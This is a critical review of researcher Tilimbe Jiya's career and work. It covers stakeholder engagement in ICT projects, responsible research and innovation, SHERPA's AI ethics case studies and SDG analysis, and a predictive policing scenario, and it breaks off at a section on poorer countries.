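# Tilimbe Jiya: career and research in computing ethics

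## Who is Tilimbe Jiya, and what posts does the record show?

Tilimbe Jiya is a researcher in computing ethics and project management. He received his doctorate from De Montfort University in Leicester, England, in September 2018. By June 2020 he was publishing from the University of Northampton, and in July 2021 he was a lecturer there, which is his last documented post. His current post is unconfirmed.

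Jiya's research starts from a practical concern about whether publicly funded technology projects benefit from involving outsiders. Projects that build new software or devices are under steady pressure to involve companies, public bodies, future users and ordinary citizens, but it is much less clear whether this does any good. *Using Theory of Change to evaluate the role of stakeholder engagement* (Jiya, 2021) describes a concerted drive for such involvement but only limited discussion of how to evaluate its results. His doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Stakeholder Engagement in ICT Research Projects* (2018), had already addressed the same gap in information and communication technology (ICT). His later papers extend his interest in responsible technology to artificial intelligence (AI) and to countries that the European debate had mostly overlooked.

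Jiya wrote the thesis and at least three articles alone: the 2021 article on evaluation, another from the same year on governing data responsibly within projects, and *Ethical Implications of Predictive Risk Intelligence*. The University of Northampton repository holds seven further works that he co-wrote, each with two to six authors and someone else named first. The findings about AI in Jiya's work are therefore usually a team's.

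### Responsible research and innovation

Most of these papers are based on responsible research and innovation (RRI), an approach that asks researchers and innovators to anticipate the effects of their work and to involve the people it affects. Suppose a team wants to build a phone app that monitors its users' health. Under ordinary research ethics, a committee would approve the trial and check the consent forms. Under RRI, the team would also talk to patients and doctors before settling the design, consider what an insurer might do with the readings, and be ready to drop a feature if they found problems with it.

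RRI has a policy version and an academic version, which partly overlap. The European Commission, its main advocate, built the policy version around six "keys": public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access, ethics and governance. A research manager can tick these off, which is useful but risky. Academics more often work with four qualities that a project should have: anticipation (thinking ahead about consequences, including unwelcome ones), inclusion (bringing in people from outside the research team), reflexivity (researchers examining their own assumptions) and responsiveness (changing something as a result). In *Reconceptualising responsible research and innovation from a Global South perspective*, Wakunuma, de Castro, Jiya and three colleagues (2021) acknowledge the difference between the policy and the broader idea. They still use "RRI" and "responsible innovation"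 interchangeably, because the two emerged in parallel and share features.

The same paper reports that critics in the literature doubt that RRI is a coherent concept, object to its fixation on technology, and reject its picture of innovation as a straight line from research to product. The doubt about coherence bears most directly on Jiya's kind of study, because evaluating whether a project turned out responsibly requires knowing what would count as success, and RRI's terms leave much of that to the evaluator.

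Stakeholder engagement is part of inclusion. It means involving people who affect a project, or whom it affects, in its decisions and activities. It ranges from an hour's consultation with a trade body to a year of designing software with the people who will use it.

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 goals that the member states of the United Nations agreed in 2015 to pursue by 2030. They aim to end poverty, protect the planet and bring prosperity to everyone. Universities now label research by goal, and Northampton's catalogue attaches three to Jiya's 2021 article on evaluation: industry and innovation, reduced inequalities, and partnerships. These labels show what a paper is about but don't measure its effects. Some of Jiya's co-authored work is about the goals themselves. Mark Ryan, Jiya and four others published an article in 2020 on the ethical balance of using AI and big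 data to promote the SDGs. In the same year, Kutoma Wakunuma, Jiya and S. Aliyu wrote about AI and SDG3 (good health and well-being) in the least developed countries, the officially listed group with the lowest incomes and weakest development indicators.

### The Leicester centre, Stahl and Wakunuma

At De Montfort, Jiya was based in the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility (CCSR), the university's research centre on the ethics of computing. Its staff belong to the computing faculty rather than to philosophy or law. European research funding plays a large part in their careers. Wakunuma has worked on several EU-funded projects, as did Jiya. Sara Wilford, whom an undated De Montfort University staff profile, *Dr Sara Helen Wilford*, lists as the centre's interim co-director, evaluates projects for the European Commission. Given these connections, it is not surprising that the centre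 took up RRI, which the Commission was promoting.

Bernd Stahl, who directed the CCSR and supervised Jiya's thesis, works on the ethics of information systems. His publications follow the field's move from computer ethics to RRI fairly closely. He published an article on RRI in information systems in 2012 and a paper with three co-authors on the move itself in 2014. In 2018 he and David Wright applied RRI to privacy, AI and big data. *Using Theory of Change to evaluate the role of stakeholder engagement* cites all three, which shows Jiya's debt to his supervisor. Jiya thanks the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, a co-author of the 2014 paper, for helping him start the doctorate before Coeckelbergh left for Vienna. In 2020 Jiya, Wright and Kevin Macnish wrote a book chapter about how predictive policing might look in 2025.

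Stahl and Jiya wrote three papers in the Northampton repository with other co-authors, all on the ethics of AI. The papers date from 2020 and 2021, during the period of SHERPA, a European project on AI and big data. Stahl has since moved to the University of Nottingham, where he is Professor of Critical Research in Technology.

Kutoma Wakunuma was the thesis's other supervisor. She studies the social and ethical implications of ICT, particularly the effects of new technologies in richer and poorer countries, and has published widely on gender and on ICT for development. She too has three papers with Jiya in the repository, one each from 2019, 2020 and 2021. The two of them wrote the first alone, on stakeholder engagement, RRI and empowerment through ICT. The second is the SDG3 paper, and the third is the six-author article on the Global South, which drew on RRING, an EU-funded project on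 responsible innovation around the world. They continued to work together after Jiya changed universities.

Wakunuma stayed in Leicester, and in February 2025 she was an Associate Professor at De Montfort University. The university's *DMU researcher among most influential women in AI ethics* announced that she was on that year's list of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics, compiled by the non-profit Women in AI Ethics. By then she had co-authored two books, *Trustworthy AI* and *Responsible AI in Africa*, and was holding workshops with Zambia's parliament to help shape the country's AI policies.

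### Posts at De Montfort and Northampton

Before entering academia, Jiya worked in industry and on social enterprise projects, according to the biographical note at the end of his 2021 article on evaluation. The note doesn't include employers or dates. The earliest dated record of his research is a 2015 paper on ethical concerns about smartphone apps for personal health monitoring, listed in the entry *Tilimbe Jiya* in the computing bibliography CSAuthors. From 2018 onwards, the documents are good enough to establish a timeline.

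| Date | Document | Post or affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Doctoral thesis | PhD, De Montfort University |
| 2019 | Author line of a journal article | CCSR, De Montfort University |
| June 2020 | Author line of a co-authored paper | Centre for Sustainable Business Practices, University of Northampton |
| 21 June 2021 | Biographical note in Jiya's article on evaluation | Programme leader, BSc Project Management, Northampton; formerly Research Fellow, De Montfort |
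| 28 July 2021 | Contributor note in the article by Wakunuma and colleagues | Lecturer in Project Management and programme leader, Northampton; formerly Research Fellow, De Montfort |

The author lines are weaker evidence than the notes, because a doctoral student, a visiting fellow and a professor can all look the same in them. The 2019 line places Jiya at the CCSR in the year after his degree, but it doesn't show whether he was employed there or in what role. It does help to date his change of university, which came between that article and June 2020, allowing for the usual delay before publication. Northampton's repository also holds the 2019 article with Wakunuma, but that doesn't show he was there in 2019, since repositories often include work that new staff did in earlier jobs.

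Jiya's title at De Montfort was Research Fellow, according to both notes, which also connect the post with international projects that the EU paid for. It is less clear whether this was formally a postdoctoral post. In British universities "research fellow" often means a salaried job for someone who has finished a doctorate, but some departments use the title for project staff who are still writing one. Neither note dates the fellowship. SATORI, a European project on ethical assessment, sponsored the thesis, so Jiya could well have been on the research staff before September 2018, after it, or both. The contributor notes to Wakunuma's 2021 article describe Edurne Inigo, one of Jiya's co-authors, as a former "postdoctoral researcher" but do not use the phrase for Jiya. This is weak evidence, because academics tend to write these notes themselves.

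Jiya's titles at Northampton are more certain. In July 2021 he was a lecturer in Project Management in the Faculty of Business and Law and led the subject's BSc "top-up", a short course that turns an earlier qualification into an honours degree. The note from June lists him only as programme leader, probably because it is brief and not because he was promoted between the two dates. He also belonged to the Centre for Sustainable Business Practices, the affiliation he had used the year before, and the university's catalogue lists his papers under Business Systems & Operations.

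After working among computing ethicists at De Montfort, Jiya taught project managers at Northampton, and his solo writing shifted toward project management. In his thesis, he describes the work as a contribution to the evaluation of stakeholder engagement and to RRI. In his 2021 article on evaluation, he puts a contribution to theory around project management first among his conclusions and suggests that the findings could apply to projects outside ICT. His other solo article from that year applies an RRI framework to data governance "in projects", which fits the new job. Both of his 2021 notes list project management first among his research interests, ahead of RRI.

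### After July 2021

For later years, the evidence is mostly an absence of records. An April 2024 copy of the University of Northampton's online staff profiles does not list Jiya. In the repository, a list generated on 19 March 2026 has nine works by him, none dated after 2021. CSAuthors dates his paper with Stahl on how organisations respond to the ethical issues of AI to 2022, the year of the journal issue, but Northampton dates it to 2021.

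The University of Northampton's *Items where Division is "Business Systems & Operations"* includes papers from 2022 and 2023 by Jiya's former or present colleagues. The repository was therefore still collecting, and the gap is specific to him, or at least not general to the division. That is far from enough to show that he left. Many lecturers who run a degree programme publish nothing for years, though papers he wrote after moving to another university would not be expected to appear in Northampton's collection.

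The missing staff profile is stronger evidence, because people who remain in post usually have one. But a list of profiles may not include all current staff, and an absence in April 2024 would not show when he left or where he went. A dated staff page or the affiliation on a new paper would settle the matter. His ORCID number, a permanent identifier that researchers keep when they change employers, is the same in CSAuthors and on the July 2021 article, so it is the surest way to match any later work to him.

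## What did Jiya's doctoral research find about stakeholder engagement?

The formal question of Jiya's thesis is how to evaluate what stakeholder engagement contributes to "socially desirable outcomes" in ICT research. He concluded that engagement works best when project leaders choose stakeholders for a clear purpose and give them relevant tasks. His evidence comes mostly from what participants told him, so it better supports an explanation of how engagement could help than a claim that it did.

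SATORI, the project that sponsored Jiya's thesis, was closely related to its subject. The name stands for Stakeholders Acting Together on the Ethical Impact Assessment of Research and Innovation, and the European Union's Seventh Framework Programme for research funded the project. Ethical impact assessment means working out the ethical consequences of research, ideally before they happen. Jiya writes that he benefited from SATORI's activities as well as its money, although it was not one of the projects he studied. Coeckelbergh helped only at the start, and Jiya doesn't list him as a supervisor.

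### A model for evaluating engagement

Earlier evaluations mostly judged engagement by its efficiency or quality, and Jiya found none that used RRI as the standard. His model splits engagement into five elements: its context, how stakeholders are identified, what they do, why they are involved, and the outcomes. In a project on hearing aids, for example, an evaluator would examine the project's aims and funding, how the team found its audiologist, what she did, why the team wanted her, and what, if anything, changed as a result.

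He matches these elements to three kinds of evaluation. Case-based evaluation, the close study of a project in its setting, covers context and identification. Theory-based evaluation sets out a chain of cause and effect, and covers activities, rationale and outcomes. Participatory evaluation brings in the people under study, whose knowledge informs everything else. Jiya combines the three so that each can offset weaknesses in the others. For example, detailed knowledge of the case can expose false assumptions behind a neat causal theory. The participatory part is fairly thin, because stakeholders took part mainly by giving interviews.

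The theory-based part produces a theory of change, an explicit account of how people expect a project's activities to lead to its intended outcomes. *Using Theory of Change to evaluate the role of stakeholder engagement* gives the example of consultation, which might increase knowledge and awareness and so lead researchers to pay more attention to ethics. If the expected outcome doesn't occur, an evaluator can use the written steps to see where to look.

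Finally, Jiya examines each project through an RRI "lens". He looks for inclusion, anticipation, reflexivity and responsiveness, as other academics do, and adds openness about methods and results. These criteria concern how people run a project. A team could meet all five and still build something that nobody uses, so meeting them doesn't by itself show that the outcomes were desirable.

### The four projects

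Jiya asked academics at De Montfort University for suitable projects and received ten suggestions. He could get access to five, but the potential interviewees in one of these, on including women in science and technology, stopped answering his emails. He anonymised the remaining four.

| Case | Aim | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | Reduce energy use in public buildings | 10 |
| Project 2 | Improve the use of ICT in secondary schools | 3 |
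| Project 3 | Improve hearing-aid technology, partly through digital games | 5 |
| Project 4 | Manage road traffic to improve air quality | 2 |

He held the interviews in 2016 and 2017, using a list of questions but following up on whatever seemed important. He also read web pages, blogs and project reports, including seven documents each for the energy and schools projects and three for the hearing-aid project. He sorted passages from the transcripts into categories taken from his model, adding new categories as they emerged. Another researcher coded a sample as a check, and Jiya saw no need to change the categories.

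Half of the interviews come from the energy project, and in at least two of the other projects Jiya interviewed few of the people the technology was for. None of the five teachers he invited replied, so the schools case relies on a local authority representative, a university facilitator and a researcher who answered by email. For the hearing-aid project, he interviewed an audiologist as the representative of the hearing community but recruited nobody as a hearing-aid user. This is a serious gap in a study of whether technology turned out well for society.

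### The energy project, step by step

The European Commission funded the energy project from 2012 to 2015. It covered more than 550 buildings in eight countries, and Jiya studied the ones in one British city. Smart meters recorded energy use and sent the readings to an online dashboard, where building users, managers and local authority staff could see them.

The project team recruited at least some stakeholders by referral. Researchers explained the project to building users, asked for their consent, held events and ran an online forum. When users found information unhelpful, the researchers tried to learn why and changed how they presented it. One building user who joined the forum had a programming background and contributed a little code. Energy specialists from the local authority used the readings to plan improvements to the buildings.

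Jiya's theory of change explains how these activities could benefit the environment. Users and researchers share what they know, which leads to a dashboard that non-specialists can understand. The dashboard and the discussions around it show people how much energy their habits consume. Because they had a say in the project, they feel it is partly theirs and are more willing to act on what they learn. They then waste less energy, which lowers carbon dioxide emissions and eventually improves public health and welfare. All of this depends on funding, working ICT in the buildings and the availability of relevant people.

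Some of the early steps failed in places. Premises officers often had other priorities, and the dashboard ran badly on computers with old browsers. The later steps have the least evidence. Interviewees said that people changed their habits, but several described savings as something they hoped for or thought possible. Jiya gives no energy figures from before and after the engagement, even though the project was metering the buildings. Lower consumption would not have shown that the forum or events saved energy, since the dashboard alone might have caused it. A better test would compare buildings with both the dashboard and the consultation to similar buildings with only the dashboard.

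### What mattered, and how strong the evidence is

The hearing-aid project shows the finding about focused identification most clearly. Its developers had never really worked with people who had hearing loss, so the team needed others who could talk to users and report back. Yet teams in these projects found many of their stakeholders through referrals and existing contacts, which is quick but can miss people without connections. In the schools project, which also recruited this way, one interviewee told Jiya that too few women were involved.

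The form of engagement also has to suit the project's purpose. The schools project was meant to help staff use technology better, and teachers who were good with it helped train those who were not. A clear rationale matters partly because stakeholders want different things. The hearing-aid team planned to release an open-source software library, but some of the small companies involved held back code and advice to protect their competitive position.

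Four case studies like these can show that a causal chain is plausible and where it tends to break, but not what would have happened without engagement, because all four projects had it. Most interviewees had given time to the projects and had reasons to think well of them, while people who lost interest were probably less likely to agree to an interview. Jiya accurately calls the links in his theories of change "assumptions".

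Jiya also says the cases validated his model, but they were a weak test. He took his main coding categories from the model, so the interviews were almost bound to fit it. The theory of change for the schools project also repeats much of the wording of the one for the energy project, including an out-of-place reference to environmental degradation.

Jiya built the theories of change after the fact, which he acknowledges makes them less useful for improving a project. He also accepts that his cases may not represent ICT research in general, that the missing teachers would have had interesting things to say, and that the balance of power between researcher and interviewee affected some answers. In response to the objection that case studies don't generalise, he argues that readers can still apply the lessons to similar settings. This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't address the problem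 of causation.

### Confusion about "responsibility"

In a pilot study, Jiya asked two people from the traffic project about "responsibility" in research, and they struggled to give clear answers. He rewrote his questions around the elements of his model instead.

Jiya returned to the problem in his first solo article after the thesis, *Stakeholders’ Contribution towards Responsible Innovation in Information and Communication Technology Research Projects* (2019). He invited 26 people and analysed 11 interviews from the energy and traffic projects. At least one of the quotations also appears in the thesis, so the article is not independent evidence.

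The participants were mostly unsure what Jiya was asking, rather than in disagreement. One replied, "What do you mean by responsibility?" Another described an assigned task, building a demonstrator of the traffic system, and then guessed that the "responsible" part was the effect on air quality. A duty within a project is quite different from an effect on society, and someone can carry out the duty perfectly without thinking about the effect.

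Jiya still concludes that stakeholders contribute to responsibility in many ways, such as providing expertise, experience, advice and money. This classification is more his than the stakeholders', and it is very broad. If designing a traffic model counts as a contribution to responsibility because cleaner air is good for people, then almost any competent work on a worthwhile project would count.

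The barriers Jiya reports are more informative. Some partners supplied data that was less valuable than expected, and one company ran into financial difficulties during a project. One interviewee said that responsibility is often not enough to persuade people, who respond to lower costs or to a policy that requires them to act responsibly. Jiya recommends making responsible innovation better known, but if that interviewee is right, this will not do much unless funders or managers also change the incentives.

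### One theory of change for several projects

In *Using Theory of Change to evaluate the role of stakeholder engagement*, Jiya combines his cases into a single theory of change. It starts with resources, relevant people and their willingness to take part. Those people consult each other, share knowledge, offer expertise and point out problems. As a result, stakeholders become more aware of responsibility issues and create the technology together, and the project's aims are more likely to outlast its funding.

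The article seems to draw on more evidence than the thesis. Besides 20 interviews, Jiya reports eight follow-up interviews and 50 questionnaires. But he doesn't say how many questionnaires came back, and he gives no results from them.

He also counts five cases, including the gender project that he had dropped from the thesis, and doesn't explain why he included it again. The follow-up interviews were with people he had already interviewed. If the original 20 are the same as in the thesis, which seems likely, his information about the fifth project must have come from questionnaires or documents. The project labels are inconsistent too. "Project G" is the hearing-aid project in his list of cases, but elsewhere in the article it involves schoolteachers and, in another passage, air quality. He describes all the cases as funded by the European Commission, but in the thesis he says the British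 government paid for the schools project. These problems don't make his general theory implausible, but they make it hard to check his claims about what happened in "all five" projects.

*Using Theory of Change to evaluate the role of stakeholder engagement* acknowledges more openly than the thesis that most of the people in the projects would not help to construct the theory of change. Jiya therefore had to build much of it from interviews and documents after the work was over. He suggests that future researchers use action research, taking an active part in a project while it is running. He had considered this for the thesis but rejected it because it would have taken too long.

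### Governing data in projects

Jiya (2021), in *Responsible Data Governance in Projects*, moved from evaluating engagement to asking who in a project should be responsible for its data. Open science encourages researchers to share data, while privacy law and security may require them to restrict it. Jiya uses AREA (anticipation, reflection, engagement and action), a version of RRI promoted by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British research funder.

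He applies it to two European projects he had worked on as a researcher: SHERPA and the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme in neuroscience and computing that began in 2013 and employed more than 800 people. He draws on his own experience and the projects' public and internal documents.

The Human Brain Project is the more concrete example. Its staff anticipated problems by writing reports on the future of medicine, computing and neuroscience. For reflection, philosophers worked with the neuroscientists. Engagement included surveys and a public portal where people could raise concerns anonymously. Action meant turning this work into policy. In 2016 the project's ethics team recommended a committee on data governance, and the project then set up a working group with representatives from all twelve of its subprojects.

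The SHERPA half is weaker because Jiya mostly describes what the project will do, although it had been running for about three years when the article appeared. He worked on both projects, which gave him access to internal documents but also meant he was assessing his colleagues' work and his own. He shows that the Human Brain Project had procedures for responsible data use, but not that they improved how it handled data. He also doesn't offer a theory of change here, which could have linked the working group to a result such as fewer privacy breaches.

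## How did Jiya come to work on the ethics of AI?

Jiya came to the ethics of AI through SHERPA, one of the two projects in his 2021 article on data governance. SHERPA began in May 2018, four months before he received his doctorate, and his supervisor, Bernd Stahl, coordinated it from the CCSR. Jiya wrote two of its ten case studies alone and co-wrote papers that compared the cases. He used much the same method as in his thesis, interviewing a few people in each organisation and reading its documents, but he now asked what might go wrong with the organisation's AI.

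### SHERPA and Jiya's part in it

SHERPA studied how "smart information systems", which combine AI (mainly machine learning) with big data analytics, affect ethics and human rights. A machine-learning program finds patterns in past data and uses them to classify or predict new cases, as when an insurer's software flags a claim as possible fraud. The researchers preferred "smart information systems" to "AI" partly because people define AI in many ways, and partly because they wanted to study the software together with the organisation using it.

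The EU provided €2.8 million, according to De Montfort University's *DMU to lead Europe-wide computer ethics project*. The 11 partners came from six countries and included the University of Twente, the research company Trilateral Research, the Finnish security firm F-Secure, the Dutch standards body and the artist Dries Depoorter. CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, lists SHERPA under a programme for advancing RRI, so for the CCSR, AI was a new application of an approach it already worked on.

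The partners carried out ten case studies of systems in use, wrote five scenarios about future ones and surveyed about 1,000 European citizens. They also ran a Delphi study, in which researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds. SHERPA's *Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems (SIS)* describes three rounds with 60 experts. The partners planned to use this work to produce a workbook for developers and proposals for regulators.

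Jiya's clearest contribution is to the case studies. *Research and Practice of AI Ethics* (Ryan, Antoniou and colleagues, 2021) credits him with two, one on science and one listed under "manufacturing and natural resources". CORDIS's *Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems (SIS)* lists both as articles by Jiya alone. *D1.1 Case studies* (Macnish, Ryan and colleagues, 2019) collects all ten cases, and Jiya is one of its ten authors. None of these documents gives his job title on the project.

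The science case, *Ethical Reflections of Human Brain Research and Smart Information Systems* (2019), drew on interviews with a biotechnologist, a data scientist and an ethicist from a neuroscience project with over 100 universities. The project was probably the Human Brain Project, so Jiya may have been interviewing colleagues. One interviewee worried that privacy rules got in the way of science. An interviewee also acknowledged that some people might have contributed data without clearly consenting.

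Macnish, Ryan and Stahl (2018) report in *Understanding Ethics and Human Rights in Smart Information Systems* that the partners had eight months for all ten cases and accepted a minimum of one interviewee per case. People with little or no background in social science wrote six of the cases. Jiya was probably not one of them, because he had already interviewed 20 people for his thesis. The partners sent drafts to the interviewees to check, but most were too busy to reply.

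### Predicting strikes from social media

The "manufacturing" case is *Ethical Implications of Predictive Risk Intelligence*. The label is slightly misleading, because the company was an Austrian start-up that made predictions and didn't manufacture anything. Its software searched social media worldwide for signs of strikes, protests and political upheaval that could delay deliveries. It covered posts in languages other than English, which gave Western companies information about places where they had no staff.

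Suppose workers at a parts factory discuss a walkout online. The software detects this and alerts a carmaker that buys from the factory, which then orders extra parts from elsewhere. The carmaker avoids a stoppage, but the strike may now put less pressure on the factory's owner. SHERPA's *How Social Media Data is Used to Predict Risk* includes this kind of problem among the ethical issues, since a prediction about a labour dispute can strengthen or weaken one side.

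Jiya interviewed the chief executive and a marketing officer, and reviewed documents. The main concerns he reports are data protection, privacy and consent. The workers in the example might have posted publicly, but they didn't agree to let a company use their posts to warn their employer's customers. He also found concerns about bias in predictions for particular clients, accuracy, trust, and whether anyone could scrutinise the process or hold the company to account.

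The start-up called its response "Responsible Data Science". It had an ethics committee with outside experts, a code of ethics that formed part of its contracts with clients, and regular discussions with employers' and workers' representatives. It also restricted exclusive access to its data on social unrest. This is sensible, because a government that alone knew about a coming protest could more easily suppress it.

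It is hard to tell how well these measures worked. Both interviewees had an interest in presenting the company well, and Jiya didn't interview a union representative, a client, a member of the ethics committee or anyone whose posts the company used. Ryan and colleagues add that staff understood how the company used its data but the public did not, and that the company regarded some of this secrecy as necessary for business.

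The start-up had to build human rights into its work to receive public money from Austria. This supports the view of an interviewee in Jiya's other 2019 article that appeals to responsibility were often less persuasive than costs or rules. Ethics could also bring in business. The start-up went on to develop services for labour unions.

### Can the SDGs show whether a system is acceptable?

In *The Ethical Balance of Using Smart Information Systems* (2020), Ryan, Antoniou and four colleagues, including Jiya, asked whether technology that promotes the SDGs might also cause ethical problems. They chose six SHERPA cases with clear links to the goals, including Jiya's science case but not the risk-prediction one.

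| Domain | Organisations | People interviewed | Related goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | A multinational | 3 | SDG2 (zero hunger), SDG12 (responsible consumption and production) |
| Science | A large research project | 3 | SDG3 (good health and well-being) |
| Energy and utilities | A national energy company | 2 | SDG7 (affordable and clean energy) |
| Human resources | A software company | 2 | SDG8 (decent work and economic growth) |
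| Government | A large municipality | 1 | SDG11 (sustainable cities and communities) |
| Sustainable development | Two municipalities, a public organisation and a telecommunications company | 4 | SDG11 |

The team held 13 interviews of 30 to 90 minutes each in these nine organisations between June and December 2018. The table adds up to 15 people, probably because the pairs in energy and human resources were each interviewed together.

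The paper's main idea is to use the SDGs to judge whether a technology is acceptable, which requires a widely shared standard. Ryan and colleagues consider human rights too abstract to apply directly, whereas the SDGs have specific targets and the agreement of 193 states. An evaluator could ask which goals a system advances and which it sets back, then compare the foreseeable benefits and harms.

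None of the 17 goals is about privacy, so a system that spied on people could still do well when judged against them. Ryan and colleagues address this by listing ethical issues separately, but they offer no rule for weighing a privacy violation against, say, a larger harvest. They also don't measure how far any of the systems advanced a goal. They link each case to a goal based on the system's purpose and the wider literature, which shows only how the system might help.

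### The farming case

The agriculture case shows how the same system can both help and harm. The company, which Macnish and colleagues identify as BASF, sold farmers digital tools that advised them on managing their crops, using information such as planting dates, harvest times and images of fields. Good advice could help farmers grow more food on the same land with less waste, which would advance SDG2.

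The advice depends on the data, however. If a farmer keeps poor records, the software may recommend the wrong treatment and the farmer may lose part of the crop. One interviewee blamed bad recommendations mainly on inaccurate or limited data rather than on the company's algorithms. That may well be right, but the company sells the algorithms and so has an interest in blaming the data.

The larger problem is that tools like these mainly serve large farms that grow a single crop, while most farms are small or in poorer countries. If only large farms can afford them, total food production could rise while small farmers fall further behind. The system could then advance one part of SDG2 while working against another, the target to double the productivity and incomes of small-scale food producers.

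Farmers also give up information that others could use against them. A trader who knew that a farmer had a large crop to sell quickly might offer a lower price. Even technical data can be personal, since a connected machine may reveal the farmer's location. Following advice that is good for one farm may also cause pollution beyond its boundary, which the software may not take into account.

Ryan and colleagues suggest cheap or free tools, open pools of data, and cooperatives or public agencies to help farmers who lack resources. These remedies address unequal access better than privacy. For instance, an open pool of farm data could help traders find out about a farmer's crop unless someone controlled what went into the pool.

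### What the other cases add

The city cases raise a different problem, dependence on suppliers. Municipalities often needed data or expertise from private companies, and several officials worried that they would become unable to stop using those companies. Public and private partners also had different goals. One interviewee said that a project was losing money and that a private company would have ended it sooner.

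In the human resources case, a company sold devices and software for tracking equipment and employees. Ryan and colleagues recommend informed consent, with a chance to opt out at any time. This may not protect workers much, because refusing an employer's request can be risky even when consent is formally voluntary.

The energy company worried that hackers could attack one part of the electricity grid and cause failures elsewhere. It had also coordinated a code of conduct on smart meters to reassure the public about privacy. But it didn't explicitly use smart information systems, and neither interviewee worked on them. The case is useful on smart meters but provides little evidence about the effects of AI on SDG7.

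Across the six cases, the researchers counted 84 mentions of privacy, 76 of security and only one of freedom. These numbers depend heavily on who was interviewed and what they were asked. The human resources case had only technical specialists, for example, while the energy case had only policy staff. The researchers also started their analysis with categories from the literature, although they could add others. The counts reflect how often each issue came up in the interviews rather than how serious it was.

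Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied few organisations, all European, and covered only six goals. Their contribution statement doesn't show what Jiya did, because it credits all six authors with every task, from software to obtaining the funding. The safest claim about his contribution is that the section on health draws on his science case.

### Academic debate and practice

In their 2021 paper, Ryan and the same five colleagues used all ten cases, with 22 interviews in 13 organisations, to compare the academic debate with practitioners' concerns. They sorted the issues in the literature by how long it might take to deal with them. Privacy and biased data are short-term issues, because developers can work on them in existing systems. Unemployment and unequal power are medium-term issues that involve society more widely. Long-term issues include superintelligence, meaning AI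 far more capable than people, and the possible moral status of machines.

The interviews matched the literature fairly closely. The team identified 26 issues, but only privacy came up in all ten cases. Trust came up in seven and responsibility in five. Practitioners talked more about trust, access to the technology and imbalances of power than the researchers had expected from the literature, and less about employment, autonomy and malicious use. They focused mostly on short-term issues and hardly mentioned long-term ones.

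The paper's explanation is that organisations concentrate on issues they can do something about. This is plausible, but the method probably contributed. The interviewers had a checklist of 17 possible issues and asked about products already in use, so someone who runs a parking chatbot had little reason to bring up superintelligence.

Practitioners often used the same words as academics but meant something different. Some interviewees confused anonymous data, which nobody can trace back to a person, with data that someone could still trace with effort. In the insurance case, a company said it asked for consent to each new use of data, but it asked the insurer that supplied the data, not the patients. Organisations generally considered privacy manageable under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that took effect in 2018. Ryan and colleagues warn that this could give them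 a false sense of security.

The 2020 paper deliberately excluded long-term questions by limiting "smart information systems" to machine-learning applications. This left out superintelligence and general AI, which would match human abilities across many kinds of task. The limit was reasonable for studying crop advice and smart meters in 2018. By late 2026, however, general-purpose models could write software, help with scientific research and work as agents on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The interviews are best read as a historical record of what some European organisations worried about before these systems existed.

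### How organisations respond

Jiya was the last of five authors on *Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2021), which used the ten cases to examine what organisations did about the problems. The study found that organisations knew about the debate on AI ethics and wanted to deal with problems early, but used only a fairly small share of the measures that academics had proposed.

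The risk-prediction start-up's ethics committee and the energy company's code of conduct are examples of such measures. A municipality that used chatbots to assist its customer service staff also had clear policies to protect their jobs, according to an interviewee. In the insurance case, however, an interviewee expected AI to reduce the number of people working on fraud but didn't say what would happen to them.

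The finding that organisations were keen to act is probably too favourable. Organisations that agree to discuss ethics with researchers are likely to be more interested in it than those that refuse, and SHERPA found nobody in banking willing to take part. The interviewees were also describing their own employers, and self-interest would normally lead them to exaggerate what those employers were doing. This makes the finding that the organisations used few of the available measures more convincing.

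The two 2021 papers and the 2020 paper reuse the same small set of interviews, so they don't independently confirm one another. They are good evidence that practitioners had thought of certain problems, and occasionally of how an organisation dealt with one. They can't show how common such concerns or responses were among European users of AI.

### Predictive policing in 2025

SHERPA used scenarios to explore technology that was not yet in wide use. In *Predictive Policing in 2025*, Macnish, Wright and Jiya (2020) imagined European police forces using AI to predict where crimes would happen and who might commit them. They intended it as a plausible story to help policymakers prepare, not as a forecast.

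The scenario began with a workshop of 23 stakeholders in late 2018. The project then asked for comments from its 27-member stakeholder board, and later from more than 1,000 contacts and visitors to its website. Twente and Trilateral, where Macnish and Wright worked, led this process. SHERPA's 2019 report on the scenarios has eight authors, and Jiya isn't one of them, so he may have joined mainly to help turn this scenario into a book chapter.

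In the story, budget cuts lead police forces to replace officers with software. Experienced officers retire, and their replacements lack the local knowledge to question a prediction. The software then appears to let fewer people do the same work, which encourages further cuts. One force tries a tool developed with Chinese data, and arrests of immigrants rise because the patterns in that data don't apply in Europe.

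The chapter is particularly good on the difficulty of measuring success. If reported burglaries fall, the software may have prevented some, but people may also have stopped reporting them because they know the police won't come.

The authors also ask whether an officer should treat someone as a suspect because of an algorithm with "80% predictive capabilities". They don't define the figure, and the answer depends on what it means. Suppose the algorithm correctly classifies 80% of people who will commit a crime and 80% of people who won't. In a group of 1,000 people, 10 of whom will commit a crime, it would flag eight of the 10 but also 198 of the 990 innocent people, so about 96% of its suspects would be innocent. If the figure instead means that 80% of the people the algorithm flags will commit a crime, one suspect in five would be innocent.

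The chapter ends with seven recommendations, including independent regulators, clear rules about whose data enters police databases, and training on false alarms and excessive trust in software. The first is a legal requirement that algorithms be explainable to the public. In the story, this rule helps criminals understand police methods and leads to a wave of hacking. Macnish and colleagues still recommend it for the sake of public trust, but they don't explain how the police should limit the damage. One way to reduce the risk would be to let the independent regulator inspect the full details and give the public a less detailed account.

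## What has Jiya written about AI and responsible innovation in poorer countries?

Jiya has co-written three papers about technology in poorer countries, all with Wakunuma as first author. Only one, from 2020, is about AI. In the other two, Jiya and the co-authors ask whether RRI, which developed around European research funding, makes sense in places with little such funding. They suggest that people there often innovate responsibly without using the term. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, mainly a few interviews and short descriptions of a few organisations.

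### A handicraft centre in India

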